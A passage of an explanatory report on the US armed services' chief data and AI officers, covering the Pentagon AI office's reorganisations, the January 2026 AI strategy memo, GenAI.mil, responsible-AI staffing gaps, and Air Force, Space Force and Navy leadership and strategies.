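# Chief data and AI officers of the US armed services

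## What do the services' data and AI chiefs do, and how are they tied to the Pentagon's own AI office?

Chief data and AI officers are the senior officials responsible for data and artificial intelligence in the US armed services. They set the standards by which a service labels, stores and shares its data, write its rules on the use of AI, and advise its civilian leaders on both. Their titles vary between services and change over time, so this report calls them all service data and AI chiefs. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the executive branch has called the Department of War since 2025) has its own AI office, which covers every service. That office was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or Pentagon CDAO, until 13 November 2026, when it became the Super Intelligence Office.

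The Pentagon has five armed services but only three military departments, each under a civilian secretary. The Department of the Army contains only the Army, the Department of the Navy contains the Navy and the Marine Corps, and the Department of the Air Force contains the Air Force and the Space Force. A data and AI chief normally works for the department, so the Air Force department's chief is also responsible for the Space Force. Susan Davenport has held that post. The Marine Corps and the Space Force have also had their own chiefs, so two officials in one department can have overlapping jobs.

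Congress requires some of these posts and leaves others to the Pentagon's discretion. The CDO Council, which brings together the government's chief data officers, traces their position to the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018. The resulting section of the U.S. Code, *Chief Data Officers*, requires the head of each agency to designate a chief data officer who is not a political appointee and who has training and experience in managing data. The same chapter counts a military department as an agency, so the Army, Navy and Air Force departments each need a chief data officer, in addition to the one for the Pentagon as a whole. The law does not require separate chief data officers for the Marine Corps and the Space Force because they are services within a department.

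The "AI" half of the title comes mainly from White House instructions. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget told agency heads to designate a chief AI officer in memorandum M-24-10, and it kept the requirement when it replaced that memorandum with M-25-21 in April 2025. Both memoranda exclude AI inside national security systems, which include weapons, intelligence and command systems, so they affect the military services less than civilian agencies. The Pentagon is also exempt from filing the inventory of AI uses that other agencies submit, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

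By statute, a chief data officer is responsible for data from collection to disposal. The CIO Council's *Chief Data Officer (CDO)*, an entry in a handbook for federal technology managers, calls the officer a "trusted partner" of the chief information officer (CIO), who runs an organisation's information technology. A service's data and AI chief often reports to the CIO. AI has added policy, risk checks and staff training to the job. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026, Pentagon officials call the division of AI work "federated". The Pentagon CDAO issues the policy, and the services carry it out with people and resources they have to find themselves.

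The chiefs mostly lack budget and command authority. A department's secretary and financial staff draw up its budget, programme managers buy its weapons and software, and commanders decide how to fight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Pentagon strategy documents also leave decisions with military leaders when AI supplies the analysis. A data and AI chief can write a standard for how a new drone should share its data, but a programme manager has to put it into the contract.

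### The Pentagon CDAO's place in the hierarchy

The dispute over the Pentagon CDAO has been largely about who the officer's boss should be, which matters because an official without a large budget or troops depends a good deal on the boss's rank. The CDAO's predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, began in 2018 under the Pentagon's CIO to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered a successor on 8 December 2021 and had it report directly to the deputy secretary, the Pentagon's second-ranking official.

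Hicks formed the new office from four existing bodies: the AI centre, the Defense Digital Service, the office of the Pentagon's chief data officer, and the team behind Advana, a department-wide data analysis platform. It reached initial operation by 1 February 2022, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024). Its functions were to lead strategy and policy on data and AI, remove obstacles to their use, build infrastructure that the services could use, and spread proven tools. After the merger, the Pentagon's chief data officer had to work with the new office but still formally reported through the CIO, as Congress had required.

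On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the office down a level, under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. Emil Michael holds that position and is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Feinberg wrote in his memo that the move was meant to link AI research more closely to fielding and to clarify who is responsible for funding the large AI platforms. The Pentagon CDAO (2025) announced that the change would speed up AI adoption across the department.

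Outsiders mostly took the opposite view. The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion", and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025) warned that it could endanger President Trump's plan for American dominance in AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force lieutenant general who founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* (2025) that "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn't a priority."

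Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting principal deputy, answered the critics in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He said the move had made AI more prominent and had "freed us up to move much more quickly", partly because the office no longer had to keep its own business staff. Mapes had an interest in defending the move, however, and the business staff is a small example. A defence official had also promised MeriTalk in August 2025 that the move would add no layers of review. MeriTalk reported a wave of departures among the office's senior leaders and technical staff, but these began at the start of the second Trump administration, so the move cannot explain all of them.

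A precedent favours the critics. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, once reported to the same under secretary, and senior defence officials reportedly said this had "impeded its influence". In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024, Congress directed that the unit's director report straight to the secretary. Secretary Pete Hegseth has since moved in the opposite direction with the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem*, announced in January 2026, which grouped the unit with the Pentagon CDAO and the research agency DARPA in a single structure under Michael's leadership.

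The office was changing leaders at the same time. Douglas Matty left as Pentagon CDAO in December 2025 to work on the Golden Dome missile defence programme, and Mapes became acting chief, DefenseScoop (2025) reported. In January 2026 Hegseth named Cameron Stanley as the permanent chief. Stanley, an Air Force veteran, came from Amazon Web Services, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Names Cameron Stanley Chief Digital and AI Officer* (2026). He had led Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in military imagery with AI, in 2021 and 2022, then spent two years as chief data officer to the under secretary for intelligence.

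### The strategy memo of 9 January 2026

Stanley's main instructions are in a six-page memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, which is the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). Hegseth orders the whole military to become "AI-first" by building AI into ordinary work and operations instead of confining it to experiments. He puts speed before most other considerations and judges moving too slowly to be more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

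The memo centres on seven "pace-setting projects", which the Pentagon CDAO must support with computing, data and models. Three concern fighting. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out new ways to fight with and against AI; Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike; and Ender's Foundry works on simulation. Two concern intelligence. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons faster, and Project Grant aims to make deterrence more "dynamic", though the memo's description is too vague to show what anyone will build. The remaining two are GenAI.mil, which offers commercial AI models to all personnel, and Enterprise Agents, which applies AI agents to office work. Each project has one accountable leader, who must show progress monthly to the deputy secretary and Michael, with a first demonstration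 to users due within six months.

The services mainly follow these projects and supply data. The table lists the orders that affect the services most directly, including two that Hegseth addressed to central officials.

| Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Each military department | Choose at least three projects of its own to "fast-follow" the pace-setting projects | 30 days (8 February 2026) |
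| Military departments and other components | Deliver their current data catalogues, listing data, interfaces and means of access, to the Pentagon CDAO | 30 days |
| Anyone who refuses a data request from the Pentagon CDAO | Justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering | 7 days, with immediate effect |
| Each service chief | Appoint an "AI Integration Lead" to develop AI and ways of fighting together | 30 days |
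| Each service and other component | Submit plans for hiring and developing AI talent to the under secretary for personnel | 60 days (10 March 2026), with a ruling within 30 days after that |
| Programme managers buying AI | Insist on modular designs with documented interfaces, so that other companies can replace parts | None given |
| Pentagon CDAO | Arrange with vendors to field new commercial models | Within 30 days of each model's public release |
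| Under secretary for acquisition | Put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services | 180 days (8 July 2026) |

The memo's data orders probably have the most force for a service data and AI chief. Before January 2026, a service could choose not to act on a request from the centre. Under the memo, the Pentagon CDAO may direct the release of any of the department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security rules. A service that objects has a week to explain itself to Michael, who oversees the Pentagon CDAO and must then resolve the matter or take it to the deputy secretary. The Pentagon CDAO also ranks the services' chosen projects by speed and impact and reports on them every month. All of this reporting goes to more senior Pentagon officials, and the memo does not provide for publishing it.

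Hegseth does not mention the services' own data and AI chiefs in the memo. His orders go to military departments, service chiefs, components and programme managers. A department secretary may well give the catalogues and the talent plan to the data and AI chief, but the memo does not require this. The AI Integration Lead complicates matters further, because this official reports to a service chief, who is a general or admiral, and must work with the Pentagon CDAO. A service can give the role to its existing data and AI chief or appoint a second AI official.

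The first partners in the pace-setting projects were not services either. The Pentagon CDAO's *Organization* page records that the office launched Swarm Forge with US Special Operations Command and Agent Network with Indo-Pacific Command. Both are joint commands, which draw forces from several services.

### GenAI.mil and the choice of models

GenAI.mil has reached more people than any other project. The Pentagon CDAO opened the platform in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, cleared for sensitive but unclassified information, and Mapes promised more models and eventually all classification levels. The platform fits a plan Michael had described to Vincent that month, in which the Pentagon would supply commercial AI directly to users (Vincent, 2025, *An early look at the Pentagon’s plan to deliver AI at scale*).

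A service that runs its own chatbot has to choose a model, get security approval for it, agree terms with the company and decide when to replace it. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon makes these choices once for everybody. The 30-day rule for new models reinforces this central control, since Hegseth told the Pentagon CDAO to settle the timetable with vendors and to make fast delivery a primary criterion in future purchases. The "any lawful use" clause also reinforces it, by stopping a vendor's usage policy from ruling out military uses that the law allows. A service data and AI chief who preferred a vendor's stricter terms would have little room to obtain them. The chief still has a say over which of the service's data to connect, how to train people, and which tasks suit the tools.

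Michael said usage grew from 80,000 people in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. These figures support Mapes's case that the office can deliver from its lower position, but they show how many people use the platform more than how much each person uses it. When the platform passed a million users, the Pentagon CDAO counted nearly 40 million prompts, or about 40 per user since the launch.

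The Pentagon supplies the services with chatbots centrally, but it does not control their other AI work, because they still have their own research budgets. GAO warned in February 2026 that Michael had little guarantee that the projects the services were paying for matched the department's priorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon’s Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026). The Pentagon CDAO can rank a service's projects, but the service can keep funding others.

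### Responsible AI and the missing staff

The Pentagon CDAO is weakest in its oversight role. "Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy, which grew out of ethical principles it adopted in February 2020. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort and left the services to carry out much of it. Hegseth's memo changed the emphasis. Under the heading of responsible AI, he called for models free of "ideological" tuning and of usage policies that limit lawful military applications, and told the Pentagon CDAO to bring existing AI guidance into line.

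GAO reviewed the programme in an October 2026 report. The Responsible AI Division, the part of the Pentagon CDAO that runs it, had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, date from a 2023 staffing memo, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary that quotes GAO at length. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring after its move to research and engineering. This gives some support to critics of the move, but only on this one function. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

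The Responsible AI Working Council, where the services' officials share information with the Pentagon's AI office, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Air Force officials told GAO that during that time they had trouble learning what other organisations were doing, while they were building their own system of AI governance. GAO also surveyed ten Pentagon organisations, including all five services, about one AI project each. Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs in use. The Marine Corps reported that the responsible-AI tools were not available on classified networks. The survey results cannot be generalised to the 378 projects that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, and GAO conducted the survey in the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's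 strategy. The Pentagon agreed to GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing gap, but GAO set no date for either.

### The Super Intelligence Office

In September 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. On 13 November, a month after GAO's report, the Pentagon announced that the CDAO was now the Super Intelligence Office, with Stanley still in charge and existing programmes and contracts continuing, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Since the order covers job titles, it also applies to the services, and the Marine Corps's AI office is among those renamed.

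The official term "superintelligence" is a label and doesn't change existing law, including the statutes and rules that mention AI by its old name. Terrill wrote in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) that researchers normally use the word for hypothetical systems that surpass human beings, and that some experts consider the official usage more aspirational than accurate.

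Most of the office's leaders disappeared from its website during the change, and complaints soon followed. In September 2026 the Pentagon CDAO's *Leadership* page had carried the names and biographies of nine officials, including the heads of its two main programmes and the deputies for warfighting, intelligence, office systems and policy. By late November only Stanley and Mapes were left, as Vincent found in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was running the Maven Smart System, the command-and-control software descended from Project Maven. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer ran it and that several other senior jobs were vacant. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, objected that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail".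 It matters to the services because Solsbury's job had been to work with them on bringing Maven into their own forces.

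## Who has led data and AI for the Air Force and Space Force, and what did they push for?

On 4 December 2026, three weeks after the Pentagon renamed its AI office, the Department of the Air Force renamed its own. The Office of the Chief Data and Artificial Intelligence Officer became the Office of the Chief Data and Super Intelligence Officer, according to an Air Force release carried by Targeted News Service. Four people have led the office, one of whom had earlier been the department's chief data officer:

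- June 2018 to December 2021: Eileen Vidrine, chief data officer. Vidrine joined the Army as an enlisted soldier in 1986, became a transportation officer the next year and later spent a decade in intelligence organisations, mostly in personnel and training, according to the Federal CDO Council's *Data Skills and Workforce Development Working Group*. She spent 2022 on loan to the White House budget office as an adviser on data.
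- January 2022 to January 2023: John Olson, the first chief data and AI officer. Olson, a brigadier general and later a major general, had worked in the aerospace industry while serving in the Reserve. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DAF’s New Data and AI Officer Envisions Digital Fluency, Seamless Environments*, he put battle management first, meaning the department's share of a plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the services. He also wanted a workforce more at ease with digital tools.
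- January 2023 to March 2024: Vidrine again, now as chief data and AI officer. Her theme was pairing data specialists with the people who run each function, as she had put it in a podcast quoted by Mitchell, in *Air Force names Eileen Vidrine chief of data and AI*.
- April to October 2024: Chandra Donelson, acting chief. MeriTalk reported her appointment on 11 April 2024, after Vidrine retired. Donelson had been the Army's deputy chief data officer for more than six years. She wanted airmen to try AI tools early, so that the department could base its policy and purchases on what they learned.
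- October 2024 onward: Susan Davenport. Davenport joined the Air Force in 1989 as a signals intelligence collector and retired in 2013 as a communications officer. The U.S. Air Force's *Susan K. Davenport* also lists 16 years at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. Her brief covered data management, analytics and "responsible and ethical" AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Department of the Air Force appoints Susan Davenport*.

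Davenport still held the post in April 2026, when the department quoted her in its announcement of new strategies. It is unconfirmed whether she still held it in December 2026, or whether she now has the title of chief data and super intelligence officer.

The office is one of four branches under the Department of the Air Force's CIO, alongside those for enterprise IT, information security and technology. The department makes it responsible for both writing data and AI policy and "implementing AI solutions", so it is partly a regulator and partly a supplier.

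### The Space Force's separate post

Donelson was also the Space Force's data and AI officer, a job she kept during her six months as acting chief for the whole department. DefenseScoop's *Chandra Donelson departs as Space Force CDAO* (2026) dates her appointment to 2023, although in her April 2026 farewell message she mentioned only "the past two years". She oversaw data, AI and software for the service and most recently led its adoption of GenAI.mil.

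During her tenure, the service published a Data and AI Strategic Action Plan for fiscal 2025 on 19 March 2025, almost halfway through that fiscal year. Colonel Nathen Iven, then the acting head of cyber and data, presented it as a way to maintain "space superiority", according to the Department of the Air Force's *Space Force publishes 2025 Data, AI strategic action plan* (2025).

Three months later, in late June 2025, the Space Force made cyber and data a separate portfolio under Charleen Laughlin, a civilian equal in rank to a three-star general, according to MeriTalk's *Space Force Names Laughlin Cyber Data Ops Chief*. Lieutenant General DeAnna Burt had previously overseen cyber and data along with operations and nuclear matters. She told an audience that the split would let the service pursue AI and automation in greater detail, DefenseScoop reported.

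Donelson then moved to a post advising the department on personnel technology, leaving the data and AI officer's job vacant. On 9 April 2026 a spokesperson identified Lieutenant Colonel Gregory Moran as acting director of the Data, AI and Software Directorate. MeriTalk's *Lt. Col. Gregory Moran Tapped as Space Force Acting CDAO* gives him Donelson's old title in its headline, but the corrected article says that job was vacant while officials rewrote its description.

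The Space Force advertised the job the next day, with a week to apply and a salary of $143,913 to $197,200, according to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF Data & AI Officer, S6D Job in Pentagon, Arlington, VA* (2026). Another copy of the advertisement, the U.S. Space Force's *USSF Data & AI Officer, S6D* (2026), lists the grade as the top of the ordinary civil service scale, just below Davenport's senior executive rank. The new officer would gather requirements from engineers, intelligence staff and operators and help design the service's data systems. It is unconfirmed who has held the job since April 2026. AFCEA NOVA's *Col Jesse Rosenbaum, USSF* lists Colonel Jesse Rosenbaum as a Space Force chief data and AI officer, but that is a separate job covering only the service's intelligence branch.

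### From "AI-ready" to "AI-first"

When Davenport took over in 2024, her task was to make the department "AI-ready" by 2025 and "AI-competitive" by 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force names Susan Davenport as new chief data and AI officer*. The strategy her office released on 20 April 2026 drops both goals. It aims for an "AI-first force", a phrase from Hegseth's January memo, but sets no deadline and does not report whether the department was ready by 2025.

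Air Force Secretary Troy Meink wrote in the foreword to the strategy (Department of the Air Force, 2026) that the department would move from "deliberate experimentation" to using AI throughout the organisation. Davenport made a similar point in the Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*, calling data and AI "no longer support functions". The strategy names five areas of use: combat decisions, maintenance and supply, office work, training and simulation, and research. It then describes five "building blocks" and divides the work among several officials, with most going to the data and AI chief and to "mission owners", the officials in charge of a particular function or operation.

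| Building block | What the department plans | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Data, technology and infrastructure | Shared computing that also works on aircraft and at bases with poor connections | The data and AI chief collects requirements and steers them through budgeting and purchasing; two acquisition offices, one for air and one for space, add expertise |
| Talent and workforce | Basic AI training for everyone, then tiered certificates and career paths | The data and AI chief sets up the training; supervisors write AI skills into job descriptions and appraisals |
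| Partnerships | Proven commercial products first, and custom work only for needs unique to warfare | The acquisition offices arrange purchases with the data and AI office; the chief information security officer sets security requirements |
| Change management | Redesigned work processes, so that AI does not simply sit on top of old ones | The data and AI chief supplies the method; mission owners change the work |
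| Governance and oversight | Faster approval and fewer internal rules | The data and AI chief runs the framework; a new emphasis on speed applies to the department's Data and AI Board and its testers |

The data and AI chief has a role in every row but gets little new power. Mission owners still decide within their own areas, and the chief has to "shepherd" shared AI needs through a budget process that others run. The department left the rules on who decides what to later guidance, so the strategy does not settle what happens when the chief and a mission owner disagree.

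The strategy calls it "a common misperception" that AI belongs with IT, either on the organisation chart or in the skills it needs, and warns that confining AI expertise to an IT department could cut it off from the work it is meant to improve. Yet the office responsible for the strategy is part of the CIO's organisation, and the strategy does not propose moving it.

### Governance as "barrier removal"

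The governance section differs most clearly from the older idea of the job. The department plans to shift its Data and AI Board from "risk management" to "aggressive barrier removal". A Data and AI Center for Excellence is to look for internal rules that slow projects down. Obstacles the center cannot remove go to the department's board and from there to a Pentagon Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute.

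Testers must also work faster, gathering enough evidence for a quick decision to field a system, "not an exhaustive checklist". They must still assess safety and cyber resilience continuously, with more assurance for riskier missions, and laws on privacy, records and information security still apply. A reasonable case for this approach is that AI models change often, so a single long test before fielding can be out of date by the time it ends. But the strategy does not specify how much evidence is enough, and it gives no board the specific job of stopping a system that tests badly.

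The strategy is similarly vague about human responsibility, and does not list decisions that a person must make. The department wants "human-machine teaming" that helps people decide, and asks mission owners to choose the form that suits their operations. It also wants autonomous capabilities for contested environments, and argues that some threats are too fast and numerous for human operators to handle alone. The phrase "ethical AI", which was part of Davenport's brief in 2024, does not appear in the strategy, though the department does ask AI staff to understand the risk of unintended bias. The department will give priority to vendors whose models it can use for "any lawful purpose", but this is a preference, whereas Hegseth called for contract language in his memo.

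None of the strategy's targets has a number or a deadline. Outsiders can check whether the department publishes the promised implementation plan, but the strategy gives no date for that either. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force Pushes ‘AI-First’ Strategy*, a spokesperson later described some of the work, including new data policies and an isolated "digital proving ground" for examining vendors' products away from live networks, but did not say how many products or systems had gone through it.

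### The data strategy and the talent plan

The companion data strategy, also by the Department of the Air Force (2026), gives a franker account of the department's problems. Poor labelling and cataloguing have made most of the department's data impossible to find or use, and staff have no catalogue they can search themselves. The strategy attributes these problems to senior leaders giving data too little priority and to the department's rule-writers producing guidance too complex to follow.

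The proposed remedy is a "data mesh", in which data stays with the organisations that know it best. These are called data domains, and a general or senior civilian leads each one. The domains check their data, describe it in a standard form and publish it as a "data product" for others to use. The data and AI chief provides a few central services (a shared catalogue, search tools and access controls). The chief also monitors whether the domains meet the standards, but the domains have to find and fix their own bad data.

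The strategy runs to 2031 and has three pillars: easier access to data, more trustworthy data, and more use of data in decisions. Some of its aims sound measurable, such as cutting the time it takes to share data between domains and raising the percentage of data that authorised users can reach. However, the department gives no starting figures or target percentages, and it lists an "inability to measure data readiness" among its own weaknesses. The Air Force department was still describing most of its data as undiscoverable in April, so any catalogue it had delivered under Hegseth's January memo was probably far from complete.

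The department approved an AI hiring and talent plan in the same month, in response to the January memo. According to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF launches plan to bolster AI workforce*, it has three parts:

- Recruiting: the department will speed up hiring for essential AI jobs, look for competitive financial incentives, and match candidates with important projects.
- Retention: a proposed "dual-track" career would let specialists rise as technical experts without becoming managers. It would also cover members of the Guard and Reserve whose AI experience comes from civilian jobs.
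- Training: everyone would learn the basics, and people in AI jobs, or seeking them, would have to prove their skill instead of just completing a course.

The last change is the most useful for judging the plan, because course completions show little beyond attendance. Outside researchers broadly agree with the emphasis on people. *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that the service's success depends on how well it places and keeps the staff who spread AI through the force. A RAND report, covered in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026), suggests short certificates that build on one another and could modernise existing military education. The department's announcement does not give the number of AI specialists it has or needs, or the cost of the incentives.

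### NIPRGPT, from experiment to shutdown

In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory launched NIPRGPT, a chatbot named after the military's unclassified network, NIPRNet. Airmen, Space Force personnel, civilian staff and contractors could use it to draft letters and background papers, answer questions and write code. Donelson, then acting chief, explained in the laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT* that "technology is learned by doing." The laboratory would measure computing use and security while users gave feedback, and the department would use the results to shape policy and talk to vendors. Officials called NIPRGPT an "experimental bridge" to commercial products that had not yet passed security checks.

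More than 80,000 airmen and Space Force personnel tried NIPRGPT in its first three months, and by December 2025 over 700,000 people across the Pentagon had, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. These counts include anyone who tried it once, so a better sign of demand is that some units asked for their own copies, as an Air Force official told Jon Harper of DefenseScoop. The official often had to redirect these units to commercial products that already met their needs, and said neither the military's own computers nor its vendors had enough computing power for the experiments.

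In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks over cybersecurity and data governance. Gabriel Chiulli, an Army technology official, said the aim was to have "guardrails in place for how we're doing AI for real", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. Some AI companies also argued that the Air Force was wasting time and money by building what it could buy. They had a commercial interest in saying so, and NIPRGPT was only partly built in-house, since it ran on customised versions of publicly available models.

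Three months after the Army's block, the Department of the Air Force published its *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025). It stated that the system was formally authorised to operate and that a certified Pentagon team had tested it by attacking it. Users could enter sensitive unclassified material, but not classified, personal, medical or export-controlled data. The FAQ also warned users that the chatbot could invent answers and that they were responsible for checking its output.

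The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025, and Davenport's office told staff that NIPRGPT would close on 31 December, when its contract ended. The department had planned to close it in 2026. Users had three weeks to move their work and no export tool, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. Their chat histories would become unavailable, and uploaded files would not transfer automatically. In its memo, the office conceded that GenAI.mil "may not meet every specific need" and promised to work on the gaps.

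Executive Gov reported that Meink then announced that both services had adopted GenAI.mil as their AI platform and were "phasing out legacy AI systems". The department gave up a tool it controlled for a larger one with commercial models and central funding. An Air Force spokesperson said NIPRGPT's usage data had helped shape the Pentagon's own approach. That is plausible because the experiment was designed to collect such data, but the spokesperson did not identify any feature of GenAI.mil that came from the experiment. Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force brigadier general now at Carnegie Mellon University, called NIPRGPT "a good first step" in making people comfortable with AI.

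### Do airmen trust the tools?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed, partly because it concerns different kinds of AI. The most favourable evidence comes from combat. In *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, Seck (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force special operations, credited an AI tool with having "saved a lot of aircraft" in Operation Epic Fury. Conley said his command had used the machine learning tools it had out of necessity. This is one commander's judgement of one tool, and it shows that units will rely on AI when they need it urgently and the benefit is clear.

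AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision, are harder to accept. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reported in September that the Air Force's future plans depend on trust, and that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with agents. The April strategy promises the training but leaves most of the permissions to later guidance.

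Too much trust in AI is also a risk. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, warned in February 2026 that chatbots can be "quite unreliable" and that users may become overconfident. In an undated Air & Space Forces Magazine article, *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the department's battle management programmes, suggested giving AI narrow tasks, so that an experienced operator has a good idea of what the result should look like and can catch mistakes. This is hard to combine with a strategy of using AI in every part of the force, because the more widely people use it, the more often they will be working outside their own expertise.

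### Fifteen months without a permanent CIO

Davenport's office did much of this work without a permanent CIO. Venice Goodwine, the CIO when NIPRGPT launched, retired in March 2025, and Jennifer Aquinas-Orozco became acting CIO that May. The department announced a permanent successor, Ashley Devoto, only in June 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *Ashley Devoto Named Air Force CIO*). Devoto spent 17 years in the Air Force's cyber community and came from the retailer Discount Tire, where she headed information security. She oversees data and AI along with about $17 billion in technology investments.

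The office kept producing policy during the gap. Before Devoto arrived, it closed NIPRGPT, released two strategies and issued the talent plan. Hegseth's January memo had already set the direction for much of this, and Meink signed both strategies himself, so releasing them did not require a permanent CIO. The vacancy probably mattered more for funding. A shared data catalogue and computing for forward bases need money over many years, and an acting official is usually less able to secure it.

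## Who has led data and AI for the Navy and Marine Corps, and what did they push for?

The Department of the Navy has relied heavily on temporary data and AI chiefs. Three of the five people known to have led the work since 2019 did so in an acting role:

- October 2019 to an unconfirmed date: Thomas Sasala, chief data officer. Sasala had held the same job in the Army, according to FedScoop's *Navy begins buildout of new CIO office naming CDO, CTO, deputies*.
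- Dates unconfirmed, between Sasala and Cole: Duncan McCaskill, acting chief data officer. The CDO Council's *Duncan McCaskill* gives the title but no dates.
- By late April 2025: Randal Cole, acting chief data and AI officer. OrangeSlices AI's *Randal Cole name Department of Navy Chief Data and AI Officer (Acting)* also calls Cole the deputy chief data officer, so this was probably a temporary step up. Cole had spent 16 years as an analyst for the department.
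- Spring 2025 to an unconfirmed date before mid-July 2026: Stuart Wagner, chief data and AI officer. Wagner had just finished a three-year term in the Air Force department's CIO office, OrangeSlices AI reported.
- July 2026: Ciro Lopez, acting chief data and AI officer. A Navy spokesperson confirmed the appointment in DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy*. It is unconfirmed who has held the post since then, or whether "super intelligence" has replaced "AI" in the title.

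The Navy also had a separate chief AI officer for a time. Brett Vaughan took that job in December 2019 while remaining the AI portfolio manager at the Office of Naval Research, according to a 2021 U.S. Naval War College biography. Knexus, an AI company that Vaughan later advised, calls him the first person to hold the post. He had left by May 2024, when ExecutiveBiz's *Public Service Veteran Brett Vaughan Added to Knexus’ Board of Advisers* described him as a former AI chief. No successor is confirmed, and by Cole's time the department had combined data and AI in a single title.

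### From data governance to "weaponization"

Sasala spent much of his tenure setting up basic rules. He created a data governance board and planned to have one deputy each for the Navy and Marine Corps, both reporting to him on operational matters, as he told AFCEA, a defence technology association. In a farewell email quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Thomas Sasala Named Deputy Director for Army’s Business Transformation Office*, he listed his achievements as a data management programme, standard roles for data staff and a department-wide analysis platform.

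The department then abolished the senior executive position attached to the chief data officer's job, which pushed Sasala out, Federal News Network reported. The department cited a new congressional cap on the number of senior executives at the Pentagon. Federal News Network called this an excuse and wrote that many people considered the move punitive. The law still required the department to have a chief data officer, but an official below senior executive rank probably has less influence over the admirals, generals and programme managers who hold the data.

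Wagner gave the job a more military purpose. In Breaking Defense's *New Navy-Marine AI and data strategy coming this fall* (2025), he argued that the Navy could not rebuild its fleet by 2027, the year by which China's leader, Xi Jinping, has reportedly told his forces to be ready to take Taiwan. But he said the Navy could improve its existing ships and aircraft faster by learning from the data they collect. His model was the war in Ukraine, where one side can answer the other's new drone or jamming technique in under 24 hours, usually with a software update.

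He saw two bureaucratic obstacles to working at that speed. The first was security classification. The rules are numerous, often unclear and sometimes contradictory, so staff tend to mark everything as classified to be safe. Wagner wanted the Pentagon to make the rules consistent, perhaps by encoding them in a "knowledge graph", a network of facts and rules that gives the same answer to the same question every time. He thought it would be safe to train language models on the rules only after that, and did not think a model could solve the problem by reading the existing ones. He had already started a programme to automate classification, called Battering Ram, while at the Air Force. In FedScoop's *Navy AI Chief Stuart Wagner champions “bits to effect”*, he said AI agents also need clear, consistent rules.

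The second obstacle was the authority to operate, the cybersecurity approval that software needs before it can run on military networks. Getting it can take months. Wagner proposed letting analysts try new tools in "sandboxes", isolated networks from which malicious software should not be able to spread. The Navy would still have to test any tool before moving it from a sandbox to a ship or an aircraft.

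Wagner said in August 2025 that the strategy containing these ideas would be signed "in the next month or so". The department released it 11 months later, when Lopez was acting chief.

### The July 2026 strategy and its five-step cycle

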